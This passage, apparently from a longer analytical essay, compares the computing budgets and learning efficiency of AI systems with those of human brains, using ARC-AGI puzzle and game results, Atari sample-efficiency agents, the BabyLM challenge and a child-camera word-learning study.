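The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. At $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes and synapses, the person uses $5\times10^{19}$ operations, and Astra probably stays within or close to that. At $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, Astra uses at least 800 times as many operations as the person.

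The excess comes from how long Astra runs, not how fast it computes. A model with a trillion active parameters needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s to process 500 tokens a second, so a single copy could run at a useful speed within the brain's budget. But in 8.1 minutes it would process only 243,000 tokens, and Astra used millions.

Lowering the model's reasoning setting doesn't solve this problem. With OpenAI's memory handling, the run cost $17,332 at the highest setting and $19,285 at the medium one. Astra needed more actions at lower settings, and each action requires another request to the model. Cheaper methods may help more. If running costs keep falling to about a third of their previous level each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimated, a factor of 8 would disappear in about two years and a factor of 140 in about four and a half.

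### Small systems on fixed budgets

The foundation's competitions limit computation by capping what entries may spend. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the cap is $50 for 120 static puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner, Nvidia's NVARC team, solved 24 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a four-billion-parameter language model. ARC Prize puts the cost at 20 cents a puzzle. The team trained the model on artificial puzzles beforehand and trained it further during the test.

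At $2 an hour, 20 cents buys six minutes on an H100, or at most $3.6\times10^{17}$ operations. A person takes about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, and in that time a brain performs $3\times10^{17}$ operations at the central estimate. NVARC therefore had roughly a person's computing budget for each puzzle, and it failed three quarters of the time. A year later several models scored above 90 per cent on the same kind of puzzle, but they were not held to that budget.

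Some much smaller networks do surprisingly well on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won the 2025 prize for the best paper, describes a network with only seven million parameters. The network starts with a guess at the answer and applies the same two layers repeatedly, improving first its internal state and then the guess. It solved 45 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Repeating the layers gives it many steps of computation with few parameters, but it learned from ARC puzzles and cannot do anything else.

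Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. The company reports that it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100. There are 400 of these puzzles, so even with training included, each one used at most about

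$$\frac{14{,}400\ \text{s}\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{400}=3.6\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is 36 seconds of a brain's running budget, and people take about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The network's score of 76 per cent is also higher than the 64 per cent that LeGris and colleagues measured in people. On this one family of puzzles, a small network appears to have matched people with about the same computation. It scored only 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that it learned a great deal about the first set but little that carries over to harder puzzles. Its designers also built some knowledge into the network, such as the two-dimensional layout of the grids.

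CompressARC solved fewer puzzles than either of these networks, but it is still better evidence for the generality claim because it trained only on the puzzle it was solving.

Interactive games are harder for small systems. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a preview contest on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 per cent with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first. This reduced pointless moves, but the agent still found solutions by chance. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes another approach to the contest, notes that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. A person finishes a whole game within minutes, but an agent with that many steps can find a short solution by systematic trial and error.

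Tufa Labs also won the first milestone prize of the 2026 competition, which ran until the end of June. ARC Prize describes the lab's new entry, The Duck, as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. Like the developers of the leading systems, Tufa Labs has moved from a network that learns during play to a model trained on a great deal of code. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the foundation offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100 per cent. Such a score would be better evidence of what an agent can do with the brain's computing budget than GPT-6.2's result is, because competition entries must run under strict limits.

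### Learning from human-sized experience

Astra takes few actions in a new game, but it has already had training that no person could repeat. The generality claim needs evidence from systems that start with little and get about as much experience as a person.

The usual test for video games allows a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. Each decision lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second this is just under two hours of play per game. The human reference scores come from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues published an agent called BBF that starts every game with an untrained network. Its average score, leaving out the best and worst quarters of its results, was slightly above the human tester's. BBF trains many times on its stored experience and uses a larger network than earlier agents of its type,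 so it learns more from the same two hours.

This is a considerable advance on the program in Dubey and colleagues' experiments, which needed millions of inputs where a person needed thousands. However, the trimmed average hides failures. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to search a town for clues, such agents score close to nothing. The games they do well in reward nearly every useful action. Also, the tester was good at the game after two hours, whereas most people can play passably within minutes.

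The BabyLM challenge limits a language model's training text to 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of thirteen. The best entry in 2024, GPT-BERT by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 per cent of the time, close to the rate of about 89 per cent for individual people. On questions about everyday facts, such as what happens when somebody pushes an object, it got about 58 per cent right, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A general learner can apparently acquire most of grammar, but little common sense, from as many words as a child hears.

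Children get their common sense largely from seeing and doing. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network from scratch on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between six months and two years of age. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The network learned word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, though it knew far fewer words than a two-year-old and understood no sentences.

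These learners show that a system with little built-in knowledge can achieve a lot in a single domain, but none of them plays nearly as flexibly as Astra or an adult. Every system at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 table started from a large pretrained model, so the evidence for the existence claim is much stronger than the evidence for the generality claim.

### Other games and longer work

If Astra and its rivals had merely specialised in ARC-AGI-3, they should do poorly on other unfamiliar tasks. *DiG-bench* (2026) independently tests whether models can discover the rules of text games. It also converts five public ARC-AGI-3 games from grids to short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than the models in the original games, but not in the text versions. Some of the models' trouble in the spring may therefore have come from seeing and handling shapes rather than from discovering rules.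 The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because the Duke harness let Opus 4.6 solve a game from the same grids. The text versions cannot settle the matter, since part of the original games' logic is spatial and could not be reproduced exactly.

Commercial games provide looser evidence. OpenAI cites a recording by Ethan Mollick of GPT-5.6 Sol completing a randomly generated daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the model could read the cards, and it had probably read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*. It scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at about the same time, so a model can do well at a new game that resembles things it has read about and still do badly at a simpler, less familiar one.

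Agents have done worse on longer tasks without a clear goal. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers received scores of reject and strong reject. A weak research idea can take up days of work before anything contradicts it, much longer than a wrong theory about a game, which soon leads to a failed move. Most people couldn't write an acceptable research paper in six days either, so this failure is stronger evidence that the agents are poor researchers than that they lack human-level flexibility.

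Astra's success on the games also didn't extend to everything else. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as the model it replaced. It made far fewer knowledge errors and improved at long office tasks, but got worse at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

The comparison with people is least complete for continual learning, in which a system keeps what it has learned and builds on it for months or years. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so what it discovers about a game is kept only in its notes and in the record of its reasoning, which compaction shortens as it grows. This works almost perfectly for a game that takes a person eight minutes. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a model that has played fifty games is better at the fifty-first. The human testers played about nine games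 in a session, so they had some practice with the format by the later ones. An adult in a new job keeps learning from it for years, and scores on short games don't show whether notes and summaries could replace that kind of learning.
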